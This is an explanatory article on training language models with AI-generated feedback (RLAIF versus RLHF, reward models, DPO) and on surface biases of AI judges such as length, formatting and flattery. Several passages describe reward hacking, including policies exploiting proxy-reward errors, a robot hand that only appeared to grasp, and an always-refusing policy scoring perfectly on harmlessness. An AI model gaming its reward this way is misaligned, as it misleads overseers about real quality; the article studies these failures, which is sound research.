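# Reward hacking and the limits of AI-generated feedback

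## What is AI-generated feedback, and how is a model trained on it?

AI-generated feedback is a language model's judgement of text that a language model has written. It may be a choice between two responses, a score out of ten, or marks against a list of criteria. Developers use it mainly in post-training, the later stage of training in which they try to make a fluent model helpful, accurate and safe. People used to supply nearly all of these judgements and still supply some.

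Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of writing. They then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Good examples are slow and expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is rarely one correct response to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

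Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that difference. People compare responses, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Christiano and colleagues popularised the standard method in 2017, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same method, but a model compares the responses instead of people. Its first version, Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), mixed human and AI labels.

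### One prompt through the pipeline

Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, names Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator prefers GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the two responses and the label recording the annotator's choice make up a preference pair. In training, both responses often come from the same model, which can give many different responses to one prompt because it draws each token at random from a set of probabilities.

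The label records which response won, but not why. GPT-4's answer is correct, but it is also longer, more courteous and more cautious, so this one pair isn't enough to separate the effect of correctness from that of length.

From thousands of such pairs, developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They usually build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

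P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns the difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives Ramaphosa a 2 and Zuma a 1, the predicted chance that a labeller picks Ramaphosa is about 73%. A difference of 3 would make it 95%, and equal scores would make it 50%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because the difference is still 1. A reward therefore has meaning only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

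Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picked Ramaphosa and 1.31 if the labeller picked Zuma. A surprising label therefore changes the scores more than an expected one, even when the surprising label is wrong.

The policy, the language model that developers want to improve, then writes a response to a new prompt, and the reward model scores it. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes that response more probable if the score was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower. This repeats over many prompts, and no labeller looks at the new responses.

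### The training objective

Left to maximise the score alone, the policy could drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy is trained to maximise the average, over prompts x and its own responses y, of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The first term is the reward. In the second, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy assigns to the response, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model assigns to it. The reference is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence), which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

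Under this objective, the best possible policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If β is 0.1 and one response scores 0.23 higher than another, its odds against the other are multiplied by about 10. If β is 1, the same advantage multiplies the odds by only 1.26. The calculation is the same whether the extra 0.23 reflects a better response or a mistake in the reward model, so the penalty limits real improvement in the same way that it limits the effect of mistakes.

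Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches a similar goal without a separate reward model. It turns the formula for the best policy around: if the policy is the reference reweighted by reward, then the reward equals β · log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a penalty on the policy itself:

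−log σ( β · [ log(π(winner) / π_ref(winner)) − log(π(loser) / π_ref(loser)) ] )

Training lowers the loss by making the winner more probable, relative to the reference, than the loser. If the policy has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's, the bracket equals 1.39. With β at 0.1, the implied chance that the winner beats the loser is still only 53%, so training still pushes strongly to widen the gap. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, also set β to 0.1. They fine-tune a model on the winning responses and then run DPO on the pairs. DPO also passes errors in the labels on to the policy.

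### The forms that AI feedback takes

In the most common form of RLAIF, an AI labeller judges which response in each pair is better, and the later steps are the same as in RLHF. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) give the labeller a prompt containing instructions, a text, two candidate summaries marked 1 and 2, and the ending "Preferred Summary=". They then take the probabilities that the labeller assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token, and rescale them to add up to one. In one variant, the labeller first writes a comparison of the summaries, which the researchers add to the prompt before they read the probabilities.

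The order of the candidates can change the labeller's verdict, so Lee and colleagues run every pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose the labeller gives "1" a probability of 0.8 when summary A comes first, but gives "2" only 0.4 when A comes second. The average for A is 0.6, so the label is 0.6 to 0.4. This soft label keeps information that a hard label of "A wins" would lose. Under Bradley-Terry, a reward model that fits the soft label exactly scores A 0.41 higher than the other summary, whereas a hard label would push the two scores apart without limit. Banerjee and colleagues deal with the order effect by sampling 32 verdicts per pair, with the candidates in random order, and taking the majority.

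A judge can also score responses while the policy trains, with no reward model in between. Lee and colleagues call this direct RLAIF. The judge rates each response from 1 to 10, and the researchers again read probabilities. If the judge gives 50% to a 7, 30% to an 8 and 20% to a 9, the score is the weighted average, 7.7, which they rescale to lie between −1 and 1. They cut out the reward model because it becomes outdated. It is trained on the starting model's responses, and the policy's responses become less like those as the policy changes. The drawback is that the judge has to run on every response during training, while an AI labeller's work is finished before reinforcement learning starts.

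Rubric scores break the judgement into separate criteria. For a question about chest pain, a developer might give five points for advice to seek urgent care, three for avoiding a firm diagnosis and two for naming common causes. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and a response that meets only the first two earns eight of the ten points, or 0.8. A rubric makes it easier to see why a response scored well, but it gives no credit for anything the rubric's writer left out.

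The judge may even be the model being trained. In one experiment on helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues scored responses with the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) that they used as the starting policy. This can work because recognising a good response can be easier than producing one, which is also why human comparison works. But a model that has learned something false may well give high scores to its own responses that repeat it.

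Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks the response rather than from a judge's opinion. The program might compare a final answer with the known result or run tests on code. This method only works for tasks where a program can check the response.

### Why developers use AI labels

The most obvious reason to use AI labels is cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67, though these are 2023 prices and now out of date. The AI estimate covered two passes through GPT-4, each with 830 tokens of prompt and 61 of reasoning. The human estimate assumed that an annotator read 304 words at Google Cloud's rate of about 11 cents per 50 words.

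Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a complete synthetic pair in 2026 costs about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summarisation. This covers writing the prompt and both responses, as well as 32 verdicts. The verdicts account for nearly all of the cost, at $1,053 of the $1,068 total for the helpfulness data. A single verdict costs about three hundredths of a cent. They put the cost of a human-labelled pair at $1.30, roughly 65 to 130 times as much as a synthetic one.

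The human cost in that ratio is less certain than the AI cost. The $1.30 is an estimate based on what another project paid its crowdworkers in 2022. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with annotators spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each. Simpler tasks cost even less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, a human label cost about 8 cents and a label from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost a tenth of a cent, though these labels classify single comments rather than compare responses. Across all these figures, human labels cost at least ten times as much as AI labels, and often a hundred times as much.

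Speed is another advantage of AI feedback. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* team produced 2,000 to 3,000 human annotations a week for about nine months, while Banerjee and colleagues' pipeline produced more than 100,000 pairs for each of its two tasks. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training that synthetic data became workable in post-training only once models of GPT-4's class arrived. Before then, the labels were too poor for their low price to matter much.

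### Reward hacking

Training maximises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality people want, which nobody can measure directly for every response. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing the task better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Some researchers use the term only when true quality falls, while others also use it when the proxy reward rises and true quality stays the same. The stage at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls is called overoptimisation.

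Lee and colleagues found a harmless case of what they suspected was reward hacking. After reinforcement learning, their policies often ended summaries with stray full stops and spaces, whether the feedback came from humans or AI. The researchers removed these characters before human raters saw the summaries.

Wang and colleagues point out that every kind of feedback leaves some gap between proxy and goal. Human labels combine many values into one number, so an authoritative tone may earn reward because it tended to win approval. AI labels add a further step, since the target is another model's approximation of what people value, including that model's blind spots. A program that checks only the final answer gives full reward to a lucky guess.

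### Three standards of quality

Calling a model "better" after training can mean that an AI judge prefers its responses, that human raters prefer them, or that they help the person who asked. These often go together, but not always, so a study that measures one does not establish the others.

Judge preference is the easiest to measure. Banerjee and colleagues use a language model to compare responses from the trained model with reference responses, and report the win rate, which is the share of comparisons the trained model wins. To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with one of them 72% of the time and the other 76%, while the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summarisation, the judge agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other 60% of the time. Samples of 50 are too small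 to rank these figures, but they suggest that the judge agrees with a person about as often as two people agree with each other. The judge and a person still disagree on roughly a quarter of comparisons, and in those cases a policy can raise its score without gaining human approval.

Human raters are the usual check on AI judges, and Lee and colleagues used them for their main results, but raters can also be wrong. Casper and colleagues stress that a reward model trained on human labels learns what people approve of, which is not always what is good. They cite a robotic hand that people trained to grasp an object using flat video images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. They also cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even though they had no time limit.

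Whether a response helps the user depends on what happens afterwards, such as whether the code runs or the advice turns out to be right. A user's thumbs-up is still a human preference, and users may give one because a response flatters them. A rater who does not follow South African politics might well prefer a polished paragraph about President Zuma to the correct but bare answer "Cyril Ramaphosa". The user might too, until a letter they addressed to Zuma is returned.

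## Do AI labels train models as well as human labels do?

A fair test of AI labels would have people and a model label the same preference pairs, then train one policy on each set of labels, keeping everything else the same. Lee and colleagues came close to this in a study they released in 2023 and presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2024.

### The comparison at Google

The researchers used PaLM 2, a family of Google language models from 2023. PaLM 2 Large produced the AI labels, while the policies and reward models all started from the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a conversation, and responding harmlessly to requests such as help with embezzlement. All three already had human labels. OpenAI had collected 92,000 comparisons of summaries, and Anthropic more than 40,000 training comparisons for each kind of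 dialogue. For RLAIF, Lee and colleagues used the same pairs of responses but replaced the human labels with AI labels.

The two training setups weren't perfectly matched. On summarisation, the reward models started from different checkpoints because each did better from its own. The researchers chose the final version of each policy by having a language model compare a few high-scoring checkpoints with the SFT baseline and by reading about a dozen responses themselves. An AI judge therefore had some influence on the RLHF policies too.

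Human raters then ranked the different policies' responses to the same prompt, without ties. Three people rated each set, for about 18,000 ratings in all. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.6 and 0.7, which the researchers considered reasonable. The summaries they saw no longer had the stray punctuation from reinforcement learning.

On summarisation, raters preferred RLAIF to the SFT baseline 71% of the time and RLHF to the baseline 73% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. In direct comparisons, raters preferred RLAIF to RLHF 50% of the time on summaries and 52% of the time on helpful dialogue. None of these differences between RLAIF and RLHF is statistically significant, but a small difference could still exist. With 500 prompts, for example, a measured win rate of 50% is consistent with a true rate of about 46% to 54%.

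For harmless dialogue, the raters marked each response as harmless or harmful instead of ranking them, because many were equally safe. They judged 88% of RLAIF responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT, and this time RLAIF's lead was significant. However, a policy that refused every request would score 100% on this measure, so the result doesn't show that the safer responses were also useful.

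Lee and colleagues also read the summaries side by side. The RLHF policy sometimes invented details, such as an age that was not in the Reddit post. The RLAIF policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences, or ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post contained no such question. In a blind ranking of 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the two policies did not differ significantly.

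### How much of the gain was length?

Both kinds of training made summaries longer. The average summary had 132 characters before reinforcement learning, 161 after RLHF and 164 after RLAIF. Raters often prefer longer responses, so some of the measured gain could come from length.

To estimate how much, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a curve that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. For a comparison of policies A and B, it has the form

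P(A wins) = σ(a + b · length of A's response / length of B's response)

The researchers fitted a and b to the raters' choices, then set the length ratio to 1 to get σ(a + b), the predicted win rate for responses of equal length. For harmless dialogue, they instead predicted how often each policy's responses would be harmless at the SFT policy's average length.

| Task and measure | As rated | At equal length |
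|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF beats SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF beats SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF beats RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF beats SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF beats SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF beats RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless responses: SFT | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless responses: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless responses: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

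On summaries, controlling for length reduces RLAIF's margin above a 50% win rate from 21 percentage points to 9, and RLHF's from 23 to 11. For both methods, more than half of the apparent improvement was therefore associated with length. RLAIF and RLHF still perform about equally well. On helpful dialogue, length made little difference.

RLAIF summaries were about 24% longer than SFT summaries on average. If the 71% and 59% win rates are treated as two points on the same curve, each extra 10% of length raised the odds of winning by roughly a quarter. This estimate is rough because the length ratio varied between comparisons.

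The correction assumes that the curve captures the real relationship between length and preference, and Lee and colleagues say that training the policies to write at similar lengths would be a better solution. The correction can also remove credit that a policy has earned, because a summary that includes one more important fact is usually longer, and a rater may prefer it for that fact. It also doesn't adjust for tone or formatting.

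The researchers also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset but left it out of the main comparison. After correcting for length, they found that neither RLHF nor RLAIF meaningfully improved on the SFT baseline on this dataset, so the two methods performed about equally.

### Less accurate reward models, equally good policies

Lee and colleagues tested the reward models on human preferences held out from training. Those trained on AI labels did worse than those trained on human labels on every task. They picked the response that people preferred 74.2% of the time on summaries, 67.8% on helpful dialogue and 69.7% on harmless dialogue, compared with 79.3%, 76.0% and 72.1% for the models trained on human labels. Yet the policies trained with the AI-label reward models were as good as the RLHF policies on summaries and helpful dialogue, and safer on harmless dialogue.

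This is partly because the test favours human labels. The held-back labels come from the same collection as the human training labels, so a reward model can gain accuracy by learning those annotators' habits. Different raters judge the final policies, and they may not share those habits. The test also uses old pairs of responses, while reinforcement learning depends on how the reward model scores the policy's new responses.

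Another of their experiments shows that choosing a reward model by its accuracy can lead to a worse policy. The researchers labelled the summaries with two prompts, one that simply asked which summary was better and one that gave detailed criteria and asked for reasoning first. The detailed prompt produced labels that matched human labels slightly more often (78.0% against 76.1%), but the reward model trained on them was less accurate (74.2% against 77.9%). After reinforcement learning, raters still preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time.

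That result suggests that small improvements in the labels matter a lot, but a third experiment suggests otherwise. Labels from PaLM 2 Extra-Small matched human labels only 62.7% of the time, yet the policy trained on them beat the SFT baseline 68% of the time, not significantly below the 71% for the policy trained on the large labeller's labels. At equal length, both win rates were 59%. Each experiment compares only two policies, so it's hard to say how policy quality depends on label quality.

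The reward model may lose some of what the labeller can detect. When the same small model scored responses directly during training, the resulting policy beat the SFT baseline 74% of the time. Raters preferred this policy to the one trained with a reward model built from the small model's labels 60% of the time, or 56% at equal length.

Lambert reports a rule of thumb from early debates about RLAIF that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise is random error, such as a tired annotator clicking the wrong button, and much of it cancels out over thousands of pairs. Bias is error in a consistent direction, and more labels of the same kind don't remove it. If the rule is right, the two kinds of label could produce equally good policies after moderate training, but AI labels could do worse under heavier training, which gives the policy more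 chance to exploit a consistent error. Lee and colleagues compared RLAIF with RLHF at only one strength of KL penalty, so their results don't settle whether this happens.

### Was the teacher too weak?

A win over the SFT baseline also depends on how good the baseline is. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) argues that many reported gains from RLAIF came from a poor first stage of training. At the time, popular open datasets for SFT contained responses from GPT-3.5, while the preference labels for the next stage came from the stronger GPT-4. A model that improved in the second stage might only have been making up for its weaker teacher in the first.

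Their experiment uses a strong model in up to three roles. It writes the responses that the policy imitates during SFT (the teacher), labels the preference pairs (the critic), and judges the finished policy (the evaluator). The prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had shared. The researchers reduced it to about 46,000 single questions with GPT-3.5's answers, then collected answers to the same questions from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

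For RLAIF, they first fine-tuned an open model on the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts, because SFT on more prompts had added little in an earlier test. For each remaining prompt, they had the critic choose between an answer from the teacher and one from the fine-tuned model, then trained on the choices with DPO. They compared this with SFT alone on the teacher's answers to every prompt. The evaluator compared each policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

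With GPT-3.5 as teacher and GPT-4 as critic, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) raised win rates by more than ten points for some models over supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on GPT-3.5's answers, although Llama 7B gained much less. But SFT on GPT-4's answers alone matched or beat this form of RLAIF for every model tested. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, the preference stage added little or nothing. The same pattern held with Claude in place of GPT-4.

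The critic and the evaluator were always the same model, with the same prompt. This should have favoured RLAIF, since its policies were trained on preferences from the same model that later scored them, but imitation still performed competitively. Because no human raters took part, the results measure only what GPT-4 or Claude preferred.

Sharma and colleagues offer a possible explanation with a toy problem in which a policy chooses one of 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of reward, and the student's on the 40th. One policy imitates 500,000 of the teacher's choices. The other learns from 500,000 correctly labelled pairs of the student's own choices, then reweights the student's probabilities by e^(r/β), the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. The policy that imitates the teacher earns a higher average reward. The labels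 improve the student, but its pairs contain almost no examples of the best actions, so training has little to reinforce.

The toy problem fits the GPT-3.5 experiment reasonably well, because its pairs contained no answers from GPT-4. When GPT-4 was also the teacher, half of the answers in the pairs were its own. The critic probably chose them most of the time, in which case DPO was largely training the policy to imitate GPT-4 again.

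The base model also mattered, and AI feedback that helps one model a great deal may do little for another of the same size. When the researchers trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, another open model, on pairs built from each other's answers, the results hardly changed. Mistral 7B won 71% of comparisons after training on its own pairs and 69% after training on Llama's. Llama 7B won 45% with its own pairs and 48% with Mistral's.

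This doesn't show that imitation could replace human feedback, and Sharma and colleagues warn against that conclusion. People can recognise better answers than they can write, so human comparisons can teach a policy to write better than the people who supplied its first examples. A strong language model doesn't have this difficulty writing answers, and asking it for a comparison can cost more than asking it for an answer because it has to read two responses first.

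The criticism affects how to read the Google study, whose summarisation baseline had learned from the human-written summaries in the Reddit dataset. These were weak examples, since raters preferred RLAIF summaries to them 79% of the time and RLHF summaries 80% of the time. Lee and colleagues did not report training Extra-Small to imitate summaries by PaLM 2 Large, which might have worked as well as RLAIF for less effort. That would not change the finding that human and AI labels gave similar results, because both policies started from the same baseline.

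A weak teacher also can't explain every gain in that study. On helpful dialogue, the policy trained on scores from its own starting checkpoint beat the SFT baseline 66% of the time, without help from a stronger model. This matters most to the leading developers, who, as Lambert points out, have no stronger model to imitate.

### Comparisons since 2024

The models in both studies date from 2023 or early 2024 and are now outdated, but few newer controlled comparisons exist. A 2026 review by Liu and colleagues still cites the Google study for the claim that RLAIF can match RLHF. Lambert says that AI feedback eventually became the default, but that no study has worked out the right balance of human and AI labels for different kinds of task.

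One reason is a shortage of public human data. According to Lambert's textbook on RLHF, as of 2026 no open model had come with all of its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Leading companies regard their human data as a competitive advantage. They may have run better comparisons privately, and their continued spending on human labels suggests that they still find those labels useful for something.

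Most of the newer public experiments use a different kind of AI labeller, a small model that first learns from human labels. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), Tao and Li trained OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model, on part of Anthropic's dialogue data and then used it to label the rest. They trained one policy on those labels and another on the original human labels for the same pairs of responses. A separate reward model scored the policy trained on AI labels about as high as the one trained on human labels, and sometimes higher. When GPT-4 compared the two on 100 prompts, it preferred each about equally often, and this held for each of five policy models.

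Tao and Li also tried larger labellers, including GPT-4, which they gave only instructions. The tiny OPT model's labels sometimes produced a better policy than GPT-4's did. But OPT had trained on thousands of examples of what these particular annotators liked, so this result shows how well it fit the dataset more than how well it judges in general. Its labels also partly reproduced human opinion, whereas PaLM 2 Large had not trained on the task's human labels.

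Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) repeated this kind of test with more models in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. They trained small labellers on 30% of the human labels, then compared human and AI labels on the other 70% of the pairs. They also tried giving more weight to pairs where the labeller was confident. The table shows how often a reward model scored the trained policy's response above the SFT model's, averaged over four sizes of policy. A rate of 50% means no improvement. OPT and Qwen are families of open models.

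| Task and model family | Human labels | AI labels | AI labels, weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, OPT | 59.9% | 61.2% | 64.8% |
| Dialogue, Qwen | 67.3% | 68.1% | 73.1% |
| Summaries, OPT | 55.2% | 50.0% | 58.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen | 58.1% | 58.7% | 63.4% |

Unweighted AI labels did about as well as human labels in three of the four rows. In the other, they did not improve on SFT. Weighted AI labels did best in all four rows, but Afzali and colleagues gave every human-labelled pair equal weight. Some of the advantage may come from giving unclear pairs less weight, which could help with human labels too.

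These numbers call for some caution because they come from single training runs and vary widely. With human labels on dialogue, for example, the OPT policy with 1.3 billion parameters scored 71.5% and the one with 2.7 billion scored 55.1%. The SFT models may also differ between columns, since each policy first imitated the responses that its own labels had marked as better. A policy could then score higher just because it started from a worse model.

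The unweighted AI labels have a stranger problem. On the combined dialogue data, Afzali and colleagues found that labellers trained by this method agreed with the human labels only about 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. If labels that poor really train a policy as well as human labels do, the human labels may contain little that DPO can use, or the labeller may have learned something that the scoring model rewards and the annotators ignored. Alternatively, the score may be too crude to show the difference.

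*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) tests labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Four people compared policies trained on the probe's labels with policies trained on 50,000 original human labels from Anthropic's data, and with policies trained on random labels as a baseline. With DPO, the probe's labels clearly beat random labels but did worse than the human labels. With IPO, a variant of DPO designed to reduce overfitting, the probe's labels beat both. The ranking of human and AI labels therefore changed with the training method, although each result rests on only 250 comparisons.

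*RLTHF* (2025) reports that combining AI labels with a small number of carefully chosen human labels beat full human labelling on both dialogue and summaries, and beat AI labels alone by a significant margin. Lee and colleagues had seen no gain from a simpler mixture. The *RLTHF* result fits the view that ordinary human labels contain enough mistakes for a cleaner set to do better.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from two sources, OpenAI's Reddit summaries from 2020 and Anthropic's dialogues from 2022. The responses are short, and most were written by models much weaker than today's. An annotator can check a two-sentence summary against a Reddit post in under a minute. These experiments don't test whether AI labels match human ones on a long legal analysis or a large change to a program, where humans and AI models are both more likely to miss something.

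## Which surface features do AI judges and reward models favour?

When a judge can't tell which of two responses is more accurate, length, layout or tone may decide the verdict. Researchers call this a bias if changing such a feature changes the verdict but not the quality of the responses. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish biases from ordinary errors. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an error, but it is biased if it accepts 7 only when the answer has headings and bold text.

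### How to tell a bias from a legitimate preference

Reward models often score longer responses higher. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets and measured the linear correlation between length and reward among responses to the same prompt. It was 0.72 for general questions, 0.55 for technical questions and 0.67 for conversations.

These correlations alone don't show a bias. As with Lee and colleagues' summaries, a longer answer may deserve its higher score because it contains more. Length may also correlate with another feature, such as formatting, that actually causes the higher score.

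A model can ignore a pattern in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied models that decide whether one sentence contradicts another. The word "never" is associated with contradiction in the training data, but a trained model may not use it as a clue. They removed patterns like this with small edits that didn't change the correct answer, then checked whether the model's prediction changed. They confirmed that BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of ten patterns, but confirmed only six for the similar RoBERTa.

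The same approach works for judges. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite a response to add one feature, such as jargon, and rewrite the result to remove that feature. Both versions come from the rewriting model, so its habits are less likely to explain a difference in score. The team tested 100 pairs for each of five features and asked three people to judge each pair.

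The human votes provide a baseline. If people also prefer the version with a numbered list, the judge's preference for it may reflect human taste. Bharadwaj and colleagues report how often a model picks the edited version and how often its choice differs from the human majority on the same pair. Both rates are useful because a model and a group of people could each pick the edited version half the time and still disagree on every pair.

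Another approach uses pairs in which style and correctness conflict. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, give an example about Schrödinger's cat, with scores from an open reward model:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct: the cat illustrates quantum superposition | 4.48 |
| Wrong: the same sentence, with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | 4.47 |
| Wrong and longer: the same error, plus a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics | 4.66 |

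The factual error lowered the reward model's score by only 0.01, while the extra clause raised it by 0.19. Under Bradley-Terry, the correct answer therefore has a 50.2% chance of beating the short wrong answer but only a 45.5% chance of beating the long one. The penalty for the error was so small that even a small bonus for the extra clause was enough to put the wrong answer ahead. Scoring the long wrong answer above the short one wouldn't prove a bias, since the extra clause is true and some readers might like it, but the clause shouldn't be enough to make a wrong answer beat a correct one.

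RM-Bench extends this idea to chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Matching every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine pairs. The correct response has the richer style in the three "easy" pairs, the styles match in the three "normal" pairs, and the incorrect response has the richer style in the three "hard" pairs. A judge that always preferred the richer style would score 100% on easy pairs and 0% on hard ones. The reward model with the best average in 2024 scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal pairs and 46.6% on hard pairs.

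When no edited pairs are available, a regression can estimate the effect of a feature from ordinary comparisons. Lee and colleagues' length correction used a single feature. With more features, the formula becomes

log-odds that A beats B = a + b₁ · (difference in length) + b₂ · (difference in bold text) + …

Here b₁ estimates the effect of length among pairs with similar amounts of bold text. The estimate can still be wrong if the formula leaves out something that matters, such as accuracy.

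### A benchmark of twelve biases

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench from pairs of responses that people had already labelled. To test a stylistic feature, they use a language model to add it to the worse response and weaken or remove it in the better one. To test the effect of order, they only swap the two responses. They then report the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after the change.

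The table shows some of their results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo are general-purpose models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and GPT-3.5 is by far the oldest. The Skywork model is the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. It scores each response separately, so the order of the responses can't affect its scores.

| Feature | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | Skywork-Reward-V2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
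|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11.2% | 30.5% | 15.5% | 66.0% |
| Attractive formatting | 22.1% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 41.1% |
| Order | 9.6% | 9.1% | – | 52.8% |
| Confident tone | 5.9% | 10.3% | 6.3% | 35.3% |
| Citations and authority | 3.1% | 5.6% | 3.6% | 28.2% |
| Agreement or flattery | 8.1% | 14.8% | 13.7% | 39.7% |

These rates overstate how much each feature affects verdicts, because some close verdicts change after almost any edit. Across all its tests, the Skywork model changed 288 verdicts from correct to wrong and 243 from wrong to correct. The net loss was 45 verdicts out of 3,004, or 1.5%. GPT-3.5 lost 1,087 correct verdicts and gained 118, a net loss of about 22%.

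The benchmark could also miss some bias. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked most of the edited pairs, and the researchers kept only those where it still preferred the better response. This filter removes pairs that the editing damaged, but it may also remove pairs whose style misled Gemini. Of the 500 pairs for length, 291 remained.

### Length

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, ran an early test of AI judges' bias toward longer answers. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the new list in front of the old one. GPT-3.5 and the first version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it in 2 of the 23 cases (8.7%).

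Recent judges are much less swayed by this kind of padding. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an audit of 21 judges, found a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all of them and below 0.005 in 17. It concludes that this bias has shrunk substantially over two generations of models. The length effects in JudgeBiasBench look much larger, probably because its judges are mostly older and its edits both lengthen the worse response and shorten the better one.

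Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that was nearly three times as long. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI preferred the correct answer to the wrong one 81.2% of the time, but only 56.2% of the time when the correct answer was padded. All three Skywork-Reward-V2 models in the study also did worse on padded answers.

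The one older model, which OpenAssistant built on DeBERTa and released in 2023, did the reverse. In mathematics, it picked the correct answer 49.5% of the time at normal length, no better than chance, and 83.7% of the time after padding, because it favoured longer answers.

Developers of the newer models had curated their data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. It is reasonable for a model to score padded answers lower, but not so much lower that a wrong answer wins. Some of the drop may be justified, though, if the small model that padded the answers also introduced mistakes.

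### Formatting

In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, models picked the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, less often than for any other feature. The preference for lists therefore looks mostly copied from people.

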